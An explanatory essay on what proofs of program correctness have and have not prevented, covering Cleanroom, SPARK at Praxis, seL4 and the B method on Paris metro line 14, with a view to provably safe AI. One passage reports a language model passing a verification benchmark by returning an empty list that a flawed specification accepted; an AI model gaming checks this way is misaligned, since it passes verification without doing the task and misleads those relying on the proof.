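# The defect record of correct-by-construction software and what it predicts for provably safe AI

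## What a correctness proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written description requires of it. Most software makers instead rely on testing, in which they run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. Since the 1980s, a few teams have built compilers, operating-system components and railway control software with such proofs. Many people have since used those systems, and some have looked for faults in them, so there is now a record of which faults the proofs prevented and which they missed. That record is also relevant to AI, because some researchers propose to use proofs to make AI systems safe.

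A proof attempt can expose errors that tests miss, even in a one-line program. Klein, Andronick and colleagues give an example in *seL4*, a fragment of C code that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, both pass and together cover every line and both branches. Yet the fragment divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, and again when x is −1 and y is 0. A competent tester would think of those inputs here, but nobody can be sure of having thought of all such inputs in a large program. Someone who tries to prove that the divisor is never zero has to account for every permitted input, and gets stuck on exactly these two kinds of case.

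### Specifications

A correctness proof shows that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, in a language with exact rules of meaning. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a specification from documentation, which describes the intended behaviour in ordinary words. Much of a specification usually consists of preconditions and postconditions. A precondition must hold of the input before the program starts. A postcondition must hold of the result when the program finishes, provided the precondition held.

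Take a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers into increasing order. A first attempt at its specification might be:

- Precondition: the input is a finite list of whole numbers.
- Postcondition: for any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, then the number at i is no larger than the number at j.

An ordinary sorting routine meets this specification, but so does a routine that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The proof for the second routine is valid and takes about a line, since an empty list contains no pair of numbers that could be out of order.

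The obvious fix, requiring the output to be the same length as the input, rules out the empty list but not much else. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington course slide, shows a loop that overwrites an array with 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result has the right length and is in order, but the original numbers are gone.

What the specification lacks is the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input, or in mathematical terms that it be a permutation of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a correct sorting function f by both conditions together:

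for every list l, permutation(f(l), l) and IsSorted(f(l)).

The proof then has two parts, one for each condition. "Permutation" needs its own definition, which is also easy to get wrong. For lists without repeats, it is enough that every number in either list also occurs in the other. But that definition would accept 3, 5 as a permutation of 3, 3, 5, so the general definition has to count how often each number occurs.

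Bursuc and colleagues came across a mistake of this sort in practice when they gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification, taken from an existing benchmark, was meant to describe a routine that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The clause meant to keep the elements the same required that a number x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this clause because both conditions are false for every x. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted its proof.

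Preconditions can have the opposite fault and demand too much. If the sorting routine's precondition required a list already in order, a routine that returned its input unchanged would pass. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports both faults in a specification written by a language model for a small Java method that switches letters between upper and lower case. The postcondition covered only lowercase input and allowed any capital letter as the result, not just the matching one. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The verification tool OpenJML accepted this specification, and it also accepted an empty one whose postcondition was "true".

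Specifications also differ in strength. The strongest property at issue in most of these projects is functional correctness, which means that the program does what its specification requires for every permitted input. A weaker property is the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. A sorting routine with only the weaker proof will never crash from such an error, but it may well return the numbers in the wrong order.

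### From specification to proof

A proof of a whole program breaks down into proof obligations, each a single logical statement that someone or something must prove. Insertion sort, one of the simplest sorting methods, shows how. It returns an empty list as it stands. Given a longer list, it sets aside the first number x, sorts the rest, and then inserts x just before the first number that is at least as large (or at the end, if there is none). The obligations are:

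1. The empty list is in order and is a permutation of itself.
2. If a list s is in order, inserting x into s gives a list in order.
3. Inserting x into s gives a permutation of x followed by s.

Obligation 1 covers lists of length zero. If the routine is right for all lists of length n, obligations 2 and 3 imply that it is right for all lists of length n + 1. By induction, it is right for every finite list. The routine must also stop, and it does because each call works on a shorter list than the one before.

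Two kinds of tools help with this work. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person writes out the proof, and a small core of the program, the proof kernel, accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. An automatic prover, such as Dafny or Verus, takes a program with its conditions written in, derives the obligations, and passes them to a solver that searches for the proofs automatically. The programmer still has to supply hints. For a sorting loop, the main hint is an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here it states that the first i numbers are in order and the whole array is a permutation of the original.

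Donaldson (2026), who worked on such tools for over a decade before turning to testing, describes a trade-off between proof assistants and automatic provers. A proof assistant lets users make the argument as intricate as the program requires, if they have the time, but the proof is often several times as long as the code. Automatic provers save much of that labour, but they are brittle. Renaming a variable can make a proof fail that succeeded the day before, which wastes time but does not let an incorrect program through.

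Proving directly that code meets its specification is too hard for anything much larger than a sorting routine, so developers use refinement. Refining a description means replacing it with a more concrete one that allows no behaviour the original forbids. Suppose the routine sorts people by age, and two of them are 40. The abstract specification permits either order for those two, so a concrete algorithm that picks one order is a refinement. To prove refinement, Klein and colleagues define a relation between concrete and abstract states, for example between cells in memory and the list they represent. They then show that every concrete step has a matching abstract step that preserves the relation. Refinements also chain, so if the code refines a detailed design and the design refines the specification, the code refines the specification.

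A chain of refinements cannot add a requirement that was missing from the initial specification. Suppose a payroll office sorts its staff by name, then sorts the result by age, expecting people of the same age to stay in alphabetical order. It needs a *stable* sort, which keeps equal items in their original order. The specification above does not require stability, so a routine that puts the 40-year-olds out of alphabetical order is still correct, even though it is useless to the office.

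### Four ways of attaching a proof

The best-documented projects used these ideas quite differently. Cleanroom, a method from IBM, relies on human argument. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) presented it as a combination of mathematical verification and statistical testing. According to UC Irvine's *Cleanroom Software Development*, structured inspections backed by formal correctness arguments replace the usual testing of individual modules. A Cleanroom team would talk through the three obligations for insertion sort and agree that they hold, but no machine would check their reasoning.

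In the B method, developers start with an abstract description and refine it step by step, making it more concrete until a tool can translate it into code. Each step produces proof obligations, and the step counts as correct only when the developers have proved them with a prover's help.

Donaldson notes that CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and its correctness proof are both written in Coq, a proof assistant. Klein and colleagues developed seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in a different order. They designed the kernel so that a proof would be feasible, wrote a prototype in Haskell, translated it by hand into C, and then proved that the C code refines the specification.

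People call all four "correct by construction", but in the strict sense the phrase means that each step of building the program comes with an argument for its correctness. B fits that description best. Cleanroom follows the same procedure with weaker arguments. CompCert comes close, since its code and proof were developed together. seL4 doesn't fit, because the C code existed first and the programmers then fixed errors found during the proof. A team that proves existing code can report how many defects the proof found, whereas developing the argument along with the program prevents many of the same mistakes from reaching the code, which leaves fewer defects to count.

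### Where a defect can survive

Even if the sorting routine has a complete, machine-checked proof that its output is in order and contains the same elements as its input, several things can go wrong when someone runs it.

The proof may cover the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's output. If the compiler mistranslates one comparison, the machine code will sort incorrectly even though the source is correct. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that a standard C compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines, probably has bugs, and may interpret C differently from the way the proof does. The routine also depends on other code to fetch its input. If that code drops the last line of a file, the output will lack that line even though the routine works correctly.

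The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly. If the routine has produced 2, 3, 5 and a single bit flips in memory, the 5 can turn into a 1, and the list is no longer in order. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the predictions of the proof no longer apply if a cosmic ray randomly changes memory.

Running time is a different kind of omission. A routine could try every arrangement of its input until it finds one in order. It would meet both conditions and always finish. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need up to 77 years. The specification allows this because it sets no time limit.

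These examples fall into three places where a defect can survive a valid proof:

- *The specification.* It is wrong, or it leaves out something that matters, so correct code does the wrong thing. The empty list, the scrambled 40-year-olds and the 77-year sort all belong here.
- *The trusted base.* This is the code and tools that the proof relies on without proving them: compilers, libraries, the interface code that fetches input, and the proof checker.
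- *The environment assumptions.* These are the things a proof takes for granted about hardware, networks, users or the physical world, such as memory that keeps what the program puts there.

The seL4 white paper similarly names three assumptions behind its proofs: the hardware behaves as expected, the specification matches what people expect, and the theorem prover is correct. The seL4 team considers the theorem prover the least worrying of the three, because its proof kernel is small and has already checked many other proofs, though newcomers tend to worry about it most. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, also list unproved operating systems, tools and specifications.

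The three places need different remedies. More proof can shrink the trusted base. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, and Heiser explains that a later proof removes this assumption by comparing the compiled program with the source. Proof helps less with a specification. One can prove that the specification has another desirable property, but that property also needs a specification, though a simpler one. Heiser notes that people's expectations of a system are informal, so no proof can show that a specification captures all of them. Environment assumptions need evidence from outside mathematics, such as measurements of how often memory fails.

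The defects later found in proved systems can all be sorted by these three places, provided the proof was valid. That is a fairly safe assumption for machine-checked proofs, but not for Cleanroom, where a team of reviewers can agree on a wrong argument and leave a defect in code they believe they have verified.

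## Defect density in Cleanroom and SPARK projects

A Cleanroom team never runs its own code, so the defects its reviewers miss are still there when independent testers first run the program. Counting the defects these testers find is a fairly easy way to measure how often the team agreed on a wrong argument. Most published results report these defects as a defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). For example, 60 defects in 20,000 lines is a density of 3 per KLOC.

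A defect density means little unless one knows when counting began, since each round of review or testing removes some defects. Mills and colleagues estimated that ordinary software of the 1980s had 50 to 60 defects per KLOC over its whole development, and 1 to 10 after delivery. Linger (1993), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, put the density at 30 to 50 at the start of unit testing, when programmers run each module separately. Programmers usually do this testing in private and don't count the defects, so many projects report only what later tests find. A project that reports 5 defects per KLOC in those later tests may have had 25 or more when its code was first run. All of these are round figures from people who developed Cleanroom.

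A low defect density does not guarantee reliable software. Mills and colleagues cite failure records that E. N. Adams compiled at IBM over many years. In IBM's major products, more than half the defects each caused a failure less than once per 1,500 years of operation. Removing over 60% of the defects could reduce the failure rate by less than 3%.

### How Cleanroom works

*Zero-Defect Software* (Mills, 1993) describes three teams in a Cleanroom project. One writes the specification, one designs and verifies the code, and one tests it. They build the program in increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines, each of which adds functions to the earlier ones.

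The specification starts as a *black box*, which gives the response to every possible input, given all the inputs before it. In Linger's example of a pocket calculator, pressing 6 after Clear, 7, 1 and 3 produces 7136, but pressing 6 after Clear, 7, 1, 3 and + produces 6. A *state box* replaces this history with stored data, such as the number on the display and whether the last key was an operator. A *clear box* is the procedure that computes the response and updates the stored data. Each box refines the one before it, so developers check the state box against the black box and the clear box against the state box.

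To check a clear box, they answer a fixed set of questions about each control structure: one for a sequence of steps, two for an if-then-else, and three for a loop. One of Linger's loops subtracts 2 from a whole number x for as long as x is greater than 1. For any x of at least 0, it should turn odd numbers into 1 and even numbers into 0. The three questions are:

- Does the loop always stop? It does, because x gets smaller on every pass.
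- If x is greater than 1, does one subtraction followed by the intended effect give the right result? It does, because subtracting 2 leaves odd numbers odd and even numbers even, and x stays at 0 or above.
- If x is 0 or 1, is it correct to do nothing? It is, because 0 is even and 1 is odd.

Although a program with loops can take infinitely many paths, it has a finite number of control structures, so the team has a finite list of questions to answer. They do this in a meeting, usually without writing the proofs down, and everyone must agree on every answer. Linger reasons that a defect can survive only if every member gets the same question wrong, but colleagues who share a misunderstanding will tend to make the same mistake.

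The developers then hand over the code without having run any of it. Mills defends this rule by arguing that at least 15% of debugging fixes introduce a new and deeper defect. The testers choose their inputs at random from a model of expected use. In Linger's illustration, users of a small program ask for an update 32% of the time, a deletion 14%, a query 46% and a printout 8%. The testers draw requests at random with those probabilities, and one resulting test is update, update, query, query, update, print. Tests like these tend to find the defects that users would run into most often. For rare but critical functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, the testers can use a separate model.

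The testers record how long the program runs between failures and estimate its mean time to failure (MTTF). Each repair changes the program, so Mills and colleagues use a formula for how reliability grows:

MTTF = M × R^c

M is the MTTF at the start, c is the number of changes so far, and R is the factor by which each change improves the MTTF. If M is 10 hours and R is 1.2, the estimate after 20 changes is about 383 hours. The formula assumes that late repairs help as much as early ones. Mills and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether M and R are exactly right, and they suggest that buyer and seller agree on the formula in their contract.

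### An experiment with student teams

Selby, Basili and Baker (1985) compared Cleanroom with a more conventional approach in a University of Maryland course. Fifteen three-person teams, ten of them using Cleanroom, each had six weeks to write the same electronic message system. The students had 1.6 years of professional experience on average, and their programs ran to between 800 and 2,300 lines. The Cleanroom teams could edit their code and check its syntax but could not run it, while the others could test as much as they liked. Both groups submitted several releases to an independent tester. On each final release, he ran 50 random user sessions based on a survey of 11 experienced users of the university's mail system.

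| Average per team | Cleanroom | Conventional | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 |
| Successful tests, ignoring repeats of the same failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 |
| Successful tests, counting repeats | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 |
| Releases delivered | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. The Cleanroom teams did better on every measure, but only the difference in releases has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. All ten Cleanroom teams delivered every release they had planned, compared with two of the five other teams.

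The experiment also had some weaknesses. The Cleanroom teams took the course in 1982 and the control teams in 1983, although Selby and his co-authors thought that any bias from this favoured the control teams. One of the five control teams had only one member, and excluding it raises the p-value for successful tests from 0.055 to 0.128. The experiment measured the share of successful tests, which cannot be converted into a defect density. The researchers also warned against extrapolating from such small programs. Mills and colleagues cited the experiment as a sign of better quality and productivity, which is a generous reading of these p-values.

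### Industrial Cleanroom projects

Linger's 1993 table covers much larger programs, mostly from IBM and NASA, with over half a million lines in total. It counts every defect found in testing from first execution onwards. The densities range from 0 to 5.1 defects per thousand lines and average 3.3, about a tenth of his estimate for ordinary code at the same stage.

Other accounts give a different average. Sommerville (2008), in *Cleanroom experience*, reports 2.3 defects per KLOC, citing a later article by Linger. In the 1993 table, 2.3 is the result for a single project, a helicopter avionics component of 33,000 lines. The later article may have averaged a different set of projects, but the correct average to cite from the 1993 table is 3.3.

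The two projects in the table in which testers found no defects were tiny, at 600 and 1,820 lines. At the average density, the smaller program would be expected to have two defects and would have none about one time in seven, so its result could easily be luck. The worst result, 5.1 per KLOC, came from a graphics editor that depended on a lot of code from other suppliers. Linger attributes all but 1.9 of the 5.1 to the interface with that code and to misunderstandings of the windowing system and the C language. Most of the defects therefore arose where the team's reasoning relied on things it had not verified.

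The defects that reviewers missed were also mostly minor. In an air traffic control prototype, testers found 63 defects, of which two were severe and five required design changes.

One product, IBM's COBOL/SF, has defect counts from two stages. This tool, which reorganises COBOL programs, had 3.4 defects per KLOC from first execution, in 52,000 lines of new code. Linger and Trammell (1996), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering Reference Model*, report that users then found seven minor errors in three years, or about 0.1 per KLOC. Both figures are good, but comparing the 3.4 with another product's after-delivery figure would make COBOL/SF look poor.

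### What tests without failures can show

Some programs had no observed failures in use. Mills lists a 25,000-line program that ran the data network for the 1980 US census for ten months, and a 65,000-line program in an IBM typewriter with millions of users. Their developers used the same style of verification as Cleanroom. Mills calls such software "zero-defect", but accepts that no finite amount of use can prove that a program has no defects.

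Statistics gives a limit on what such a record can prove. Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then the probability that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n successes would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper bound with 95% confidence.

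The 600-line program in Linger's table passed all 130 of its random tests. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/130, or 2.3%, so the tests cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 50.

Field use can provide much more evidence. Linger and Trammell describe an IBM device controller that had no failures in three years at over 300 customer sites. If each site ran it continuously and would have reported any failure, the sites accumulated 900 years of operation, or about 7.9 million hours. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about one in 2.6 million hours. But a common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

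Estimating a failure rate from tests assumes that the tests resemble real use, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the program in the meantime. For Mills, certification starts again after any repair, and the earlier tests no longer count. The MTTF formula avoids starting again, but only by assuming a pattern of improvement. Evidence for very low failure rates therefore has to come from something other than testing, and a proof is one candidate because it covers every permitted input.

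### The Praxis projects

Praxis, a British software company, sold software built this way and called its approach Correctness by Construction. It usually used Z, a mathematical notation for specifications, and SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language. Programmers annotate SPARK code with conditions, which SPARK's tools turn into proof obligations.

CDIS, an early Praxis project, used neither Cleanroom nor SPARK. Praxis delivered this information system for air traffic controllers to the UK Civil Aviation Authority in 1992. According to Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, it had about 200,000 lines of C. Praxis wrote the specification in VDM, a mathematical notation, then designed some modules formally and others informally. It did few proofs, although Finney (1998) notes that trying to prove part of the network software exposed a concurrency problem that testing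 would have missed.

Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, used the company's fault records to compare formally and informally designed modules. Finney reproduces their figures. Before delivery, fault reports led to 19.6 code changes per KLOC in the formal modules and 21.0 in the informal ones. In the two years after delivery, they led to 0.58 and 1.61. One possible explanation is that the formal modules were easier to test, so testing removed more of their defects before delivery.

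There are other explanations, though. Praxis used formal design mainly for the critical modules and gave those to its best developers. It designed the user interface informally, and users quickly notice faults in an interface. Changes before delivery also ranged from 9.1 to 25.2 per KLOC depending on the notation, a larger difference than that between formal and informal design. Finney found no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code. Since the whole system had a formal specification, the comparison could not show whether that specification helped, but Finney thinks it probably explains why the code was unusually simple throughout.

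SHOLIS, which warns naval crews when conditions are unsafe for a helicopter to take off or land, is a better test of proof. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that engineers wrote about 150 proofs about the Z specification, largely by hand, and that the code had about 9,000 proof obligations. About 5,900 of these obligations concerned run-time errors and covered the whole program. The engineers attempted to prove functional correctness only for the most safety-critical parts. SPARK's automatic tool proved 6,800 of the 9,000 obligations.

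The SHOLIS project recorded 330 defects, from specification through to customer acceptance. The system has 133,000 lines, of which 27,000 are Ada declarations and statements and the rest are annotations, comments and blank lines. The density is 2.5 defects per KLOC if every line is counted, or 12 if only declarations and statements are. The navy had not yet put the system into service when King and colleagues wrote, so there is no figure for defects in use.

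Unusually, the SHOLIS team recorded which activity found each defect and how much work each activity took. *Fault Breakdown*, a University of Texas course slide, lists the percentages. The last column below is calculated from the totals of 330 defects and 19 person-years.

| Activity | Share of defects found | Share of total effort | Defects found per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 111 |
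| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 39 |
| Integration tests | 1.25% | 1% | 22 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 20 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 14 |
| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% | 11 |

Most of the remaining defects came to light during detailed design, coding and informal testing.

The Z proofs were done first, when there were more defects to find, but a comparison within the project suggests that timing does not fully explain their results. While the provers worked on the Z specification, a separate team spent a similar amount of effort studying the same document to write test cases. The provers found 50 defects in it and the test writers found four, even though both teams had already reviewed the document.

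King and colleagues classify 32 of the defects that the Z proofs exposed. In 11 of them the specification contradicted itself, and in seven it left out a case, such as an attempt to increase a value beyond its upper limit. In another six it was consistent but described the wrong behaviour. The provers noticed those six because they had to work out exactly what the specification meant, not because a proof had failed.

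The code proofs mostly found possible run-time errors, such as overflows, in very unlikely circumstances. They also revealed a path through the program that broke one of the conditions behind the safety proofs. Once the developer understood the problem, he could put the system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons. The team had done much of the unit testing before the code proofs, so there were fewer defects left to find.

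Testing found errors that the proofs could not. Unit tests exposed faults in two small but critical calculations involving rounding, which SPARK's proof tools could not reason about precisely. System validation often found errors in the requirements or in their translation into Z, and code that faithfully implemented the Z would have contained those errors too. King and colleagues add that they had not analysed how serious the defects were, and that 330 defects from one project are too few to support firm conclusions.

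Praxis reported much lower densities after delivery for later work. Ross, who profiled the company for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2005, wrote that it claimed less than one error per 10,000 delivered lines, or 0.1 per KLOC. Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman of Praxis reported in 2002 that MULTOS CA, a system that issues digital certificates for smart cards, had four defects in its first year of use. The system had about 100,000 lines, so the density was 0.04 per KLOC, but only some of the code was in SPARK.

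Tokeneer shows how much a measured defect density depends on how hard people look for defects. Praxis built this system of about 10,000 lines of code, which controls entry to a secure room, as a demonstration for the US National Security Agency. In the first two years after its public release in 2008, people found two problems. Yannick Moy and Angela Wallenburg then examined it systematically with other analysis tools and code reviews, and reported 20 more in *Tokeneer: Beyond Formal Program Verification* (2010). About half were defects that could make the system fail. Of these, only two were in the SPARK code, and the others were in the surrounding ordinary Ada code, which Praxis had not proved.

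### Whether the method deserves the credit

The low defect density in these projects may have had causes other than the proofs. Sommerville points out that most reports of Cleanroom's success come from its developers. Linger worked at the IBM centre that taught Cleanroom to other organisations. Sommerville also notes that the companies using Cleanroom were technologically advanced, with skilled and committed engineers. The SHOLIS provers were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked in formal methods for several years. People like that would probably write better code than average with any method. Companies are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures, which makes these projects a less reliable basis for forecasts about AI.

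Linger's table also has no control group. It compares Cleanroom projects with a rough industry average rather than with similar teams writing similar programs. Pfleeger and Hatton complain that people usually think of evaluating a method only after using it, when it is too late to collect the right data.

Defenders have several replies. Hall argued in 2007 that requirements errors are the most common kind and cost more to fix the later they are found, so a method that finds them early saves money. He also said the aim should be to address the major risks, which doesn't require proving every piece of a system. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, adds that anyone weighing the SHOLIS results should remember that the project was about 15 years old by then and that the use of formal techniques had progressed since. These replies are reasonable, but they don't address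 the problem of skilled teams.

Comparisons within a single organisation rule out differences between companies as an explanation for lower defect rates. Mills and colleagues describe an early project in which developers verified about half of the product and debugged the rest. The verified half had a quarter of the errors and caused less than 10% of the severe failures. At Philips Healthcare, Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues compared code produced with ASD, a commercial formal method, with code written in other ways, and found far fewer defects and higher productivity with ASD. In such comparisons, however, managers may still have given the verified parts to their best people, as Praxis did on CDIS.

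The SHOLIS comparison between provers and test writers is probably the best answer to the objection. Both groups worked for Praxis and studied the same specification at the same time with similar effort. The provers may have been better at reading Z, but it is hard to believe that skill alone explains a difference of 50 to four.

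## Refinement from specification to code: the B method on driverless trains

The B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed around 1990, uses a single notation from the specification down to the code, instead of a pair such as Z and SPARK. Its users prove every step. Its best-known product is the safety software for line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998 under the project name Météor. The companies behind the software often say that nobody has found a bug in it since they finished the proofs. The evidence for this claim is better for the years in service than for the tests before the opening.

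### A small B machine

A B specification consists of *abstract machines*. Each machine has a state, an invariant that must always be true of the state, and operations that change the state. A machine for the doors of a driverless train could have two variables: *moving*, which is true or false, and *open_doors*, the set of doors that are open. At the start, the train is standing with all its doors shut. The invariant is that a moving train has no open doors:

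moving = TRUE ⇒ open_doors = ∅

The machine has four operations:

- *open(d)*: if moving is FALSE, add door d to open_doors.
- *close(d)*: remove d from open_doors.
- *depart*: if open_doors is empty, set moving to TRUE.
- *stop*: set moving to FALSE.

Each operation has a proof obligation, which is to show that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. If the train is standing, open(d) leaves it standing, so the invariant holds whatever the doors do. If the train is moving, open(d) changes nothing. Once the developers have proved this for all four operations and checked that the starting state satisfies the invariant, they know that no sequence of operations can lead to a moving train with an open door.

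If the developer forgot the condition in open(d), the obligation would require the set open_doors ∪ {d} to be empty on a moving train. That set contains d, so it cannot be empty. The proof would fail, and the developer would find the mistake before writing any code.

In the next step, refinement, the developer replaces the set open_doors with an array, *door_open*, that holds TRUE or FALSE for each door, because programming languages such as Ada handle arrays more easily than sets. A linking invariant requires that d is in open_doors exactly when door_open(d) is TRUE. The developers of the Roissy airport shuttle replaced their set of occupied track sections in the same way, as they show in *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021).

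The depart operation now has to loop through the array. Its new proof obligation is that whenever the array matches the set, the concrete operation does something the abstract one allows, and the array and set still match afterwards. If the loop started at door 2 by mistake and only door 1 was open, the concrete operation would set moving to TRUE while the abstract one would leave it FALSE. The obligation would then be false, so nobody could prove it.

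Once the program contains only constructs that ordinary programming languages also have, a tool translates it into Ada. The result for depart would look roughly like this:

```
procedure Depart is
   All_Shut : Boolean := True;
begin
   for D in Door loop
      if Door_Open (D) then All_Shut := False; end if;
   end loop;
   if All_Shut then Moving := True; end if;
end Depart;
```

Dollé, an engineer at Siemens, gave a similar example in the magazine *Le Rail* (2007). A train that covers the points from a to b must apply its emergency brake if it overlaps a forbidden zone from c to d. His refinement replaces the overlap test with comparisons of whole numbers, and one branch leaves the brake off if b ≤ c. But if b equals c, one end of the train is on the first point of the zone. The proof obligation for this branch is therefore false, and the comparison should be b < c. Dollé leaves the proof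 as an exercise for the reader, so the error may be deliberate. Tests could easily miss the error because it matters only when b equals c.

### Three railway projects

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, became interested in proof because of SACEM, its first computerised train protection system, which it was introducing on a suburban line in the 1980s. According to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), track trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the planned validation had ended. RATP asked a group of experts, including Abrial, to verify the finished code. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before the system entered service in 1989. RATP then paid to turn the manufacturer Alstom's in-house tool into a commercial product, Atelier B, and required Matra Transport International, the builder of Météor, to use it. Matra's train control business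 later became part of Siemens.

Siemens later used B for a shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris and for the Canarsie Line of the New York subway. The figures below come mainly from Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, and from Dollé. Mentré's *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (2014) provides the comparison for Canarsie's Ada code.

| | Météor | Roissy shuttle | Canarsie Line |
|---|---|---|---|
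| Entered service | 1998 | 2007 | 2006 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 | about 270,000 |
| Lines of Ada from B | 86,000 | 158,000 | over 86,000 for the on-board part alone |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | over 80,000 |

Atelier B proved most of the obligations automatically. People guided the proofs of the rest, 8.1% for Météor and 3.3% for Roissy, which took 7.1 and 4.6 person-months respectively. Météor's engineers refined their models by hand, whereas a tool later produced about three quarters of Canarsie's concrete model. The developers of these systems did no unit testing of the proved code but kept the functional tests, which check the behaviour of the whole program.

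### The claim that nobody found a bug

CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, made the broadest form of the claim. Its *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007) reported that no bugs had been found after the proofs, whether in functional validation, integration validation, on-site tests or operation since October 1998, and that the safety-critical software was still in version 1.0. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) repeated all this. The 2020 update of that paper, by Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, left out the version number but kept the rest.

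Siemens and RATP have made weaker claims. Dollé wrote in 2007 that nobody had observed an anomaly in software of this type since Météor entered service, but this claim does not cover the tests before then. Bonvoisin, who headed RATP's division for reliability and safety, wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed any modification in service. That could be true even if the software had a few harmless defects that nobody bothered to fix. Claude Hennebert, also of RATP, said in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY reprinted the remark in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024).

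RATP also validated Météor itself, separately from the builder. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how the team listed properties that the software had to satisfy. One was that a train may receive a target to drive towards only if it is equipped, it is in automatic mode, and the system knows its position. The team then built 23 models of the safety functions in notations other than B. They used these models to design more than 5,000 tests, ran the tests on the actual equipment connected to a simulator, and judged the results against the models.

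This work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three applications and three versions. The builder corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

The 110 anomalies are hard to reconcile with CLEARSY's statement that functional validation found no bugs. Some may have been in early versions, before the proofs were complete, or in safety-critical code that Matra did not write in B. Others may have come from errors in the B specification that the code implemented faithfully. CLEARSY could still be right about these if "bug" means only a mismatch between code and specification. But a valid proof rules out such mismatches, so the claim would then say little more than that the proof was valid. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many anomalies were in proved code or how serious they were.

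Dividing the 110 anomalies by the 86,000 lines of Ada from B gives 1.3 per thousand lines. Boulanger and Gallardo count 150,000 lines including data, which would lower the rate to 0.7. Both rates are below the Cleanroom average of 3.3, but that average includes every defect from first execution onwards, while the 110 anomalies exclude those found by the tests Matra ran on Météor in parallel with RATP's.

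RATP's figure is the closest thing to an independent count. Its validators worked separately from Matra, but RATP had paid for Atelier B and had good reason to want the method to succeed. The evidence for the years in service consists of statements from the tool's maker, the builder and the operator. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026), which Lecomte co-wrote, gives no defect count in its account of line 14.

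Suppose that all these statements are true and that there were no dangerous software failures from 1998 to 2016. If 19 trains ran for 20 hours a day, they ran for about 2.5 million hours in total. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures is then about one in 830,000 hours, with 95% confidence. That is a good result, but the bound is far above the Canarsie system's design target of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

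There is other evidence that proof finds defects that tests miss. From 2010, RATP applied proofs to finished software from suppliers that had not used B. Bonvoisin reports that the proofs always revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. He gives no numbers, and the proof method was RATP's own, but the bugs were in real code that had already been through a supplier's normal tests.

### What lay outside the proof

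Abrial notes that only the safety-critical parts of the Météor and Roissy software, about a third of the total, were written in B. Dollé (2007), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, describes how Siemens divided the Canarsie system. The proved software calculates where each train is and how far it may go, checks its speed and commands the emergency brake. Safety does not depend on the radio, the motor or the ordinary service brake, so their software is not in B. But some safety-critical parts are not in B either, including the sensors, the low-level input/output code and the configuration files.

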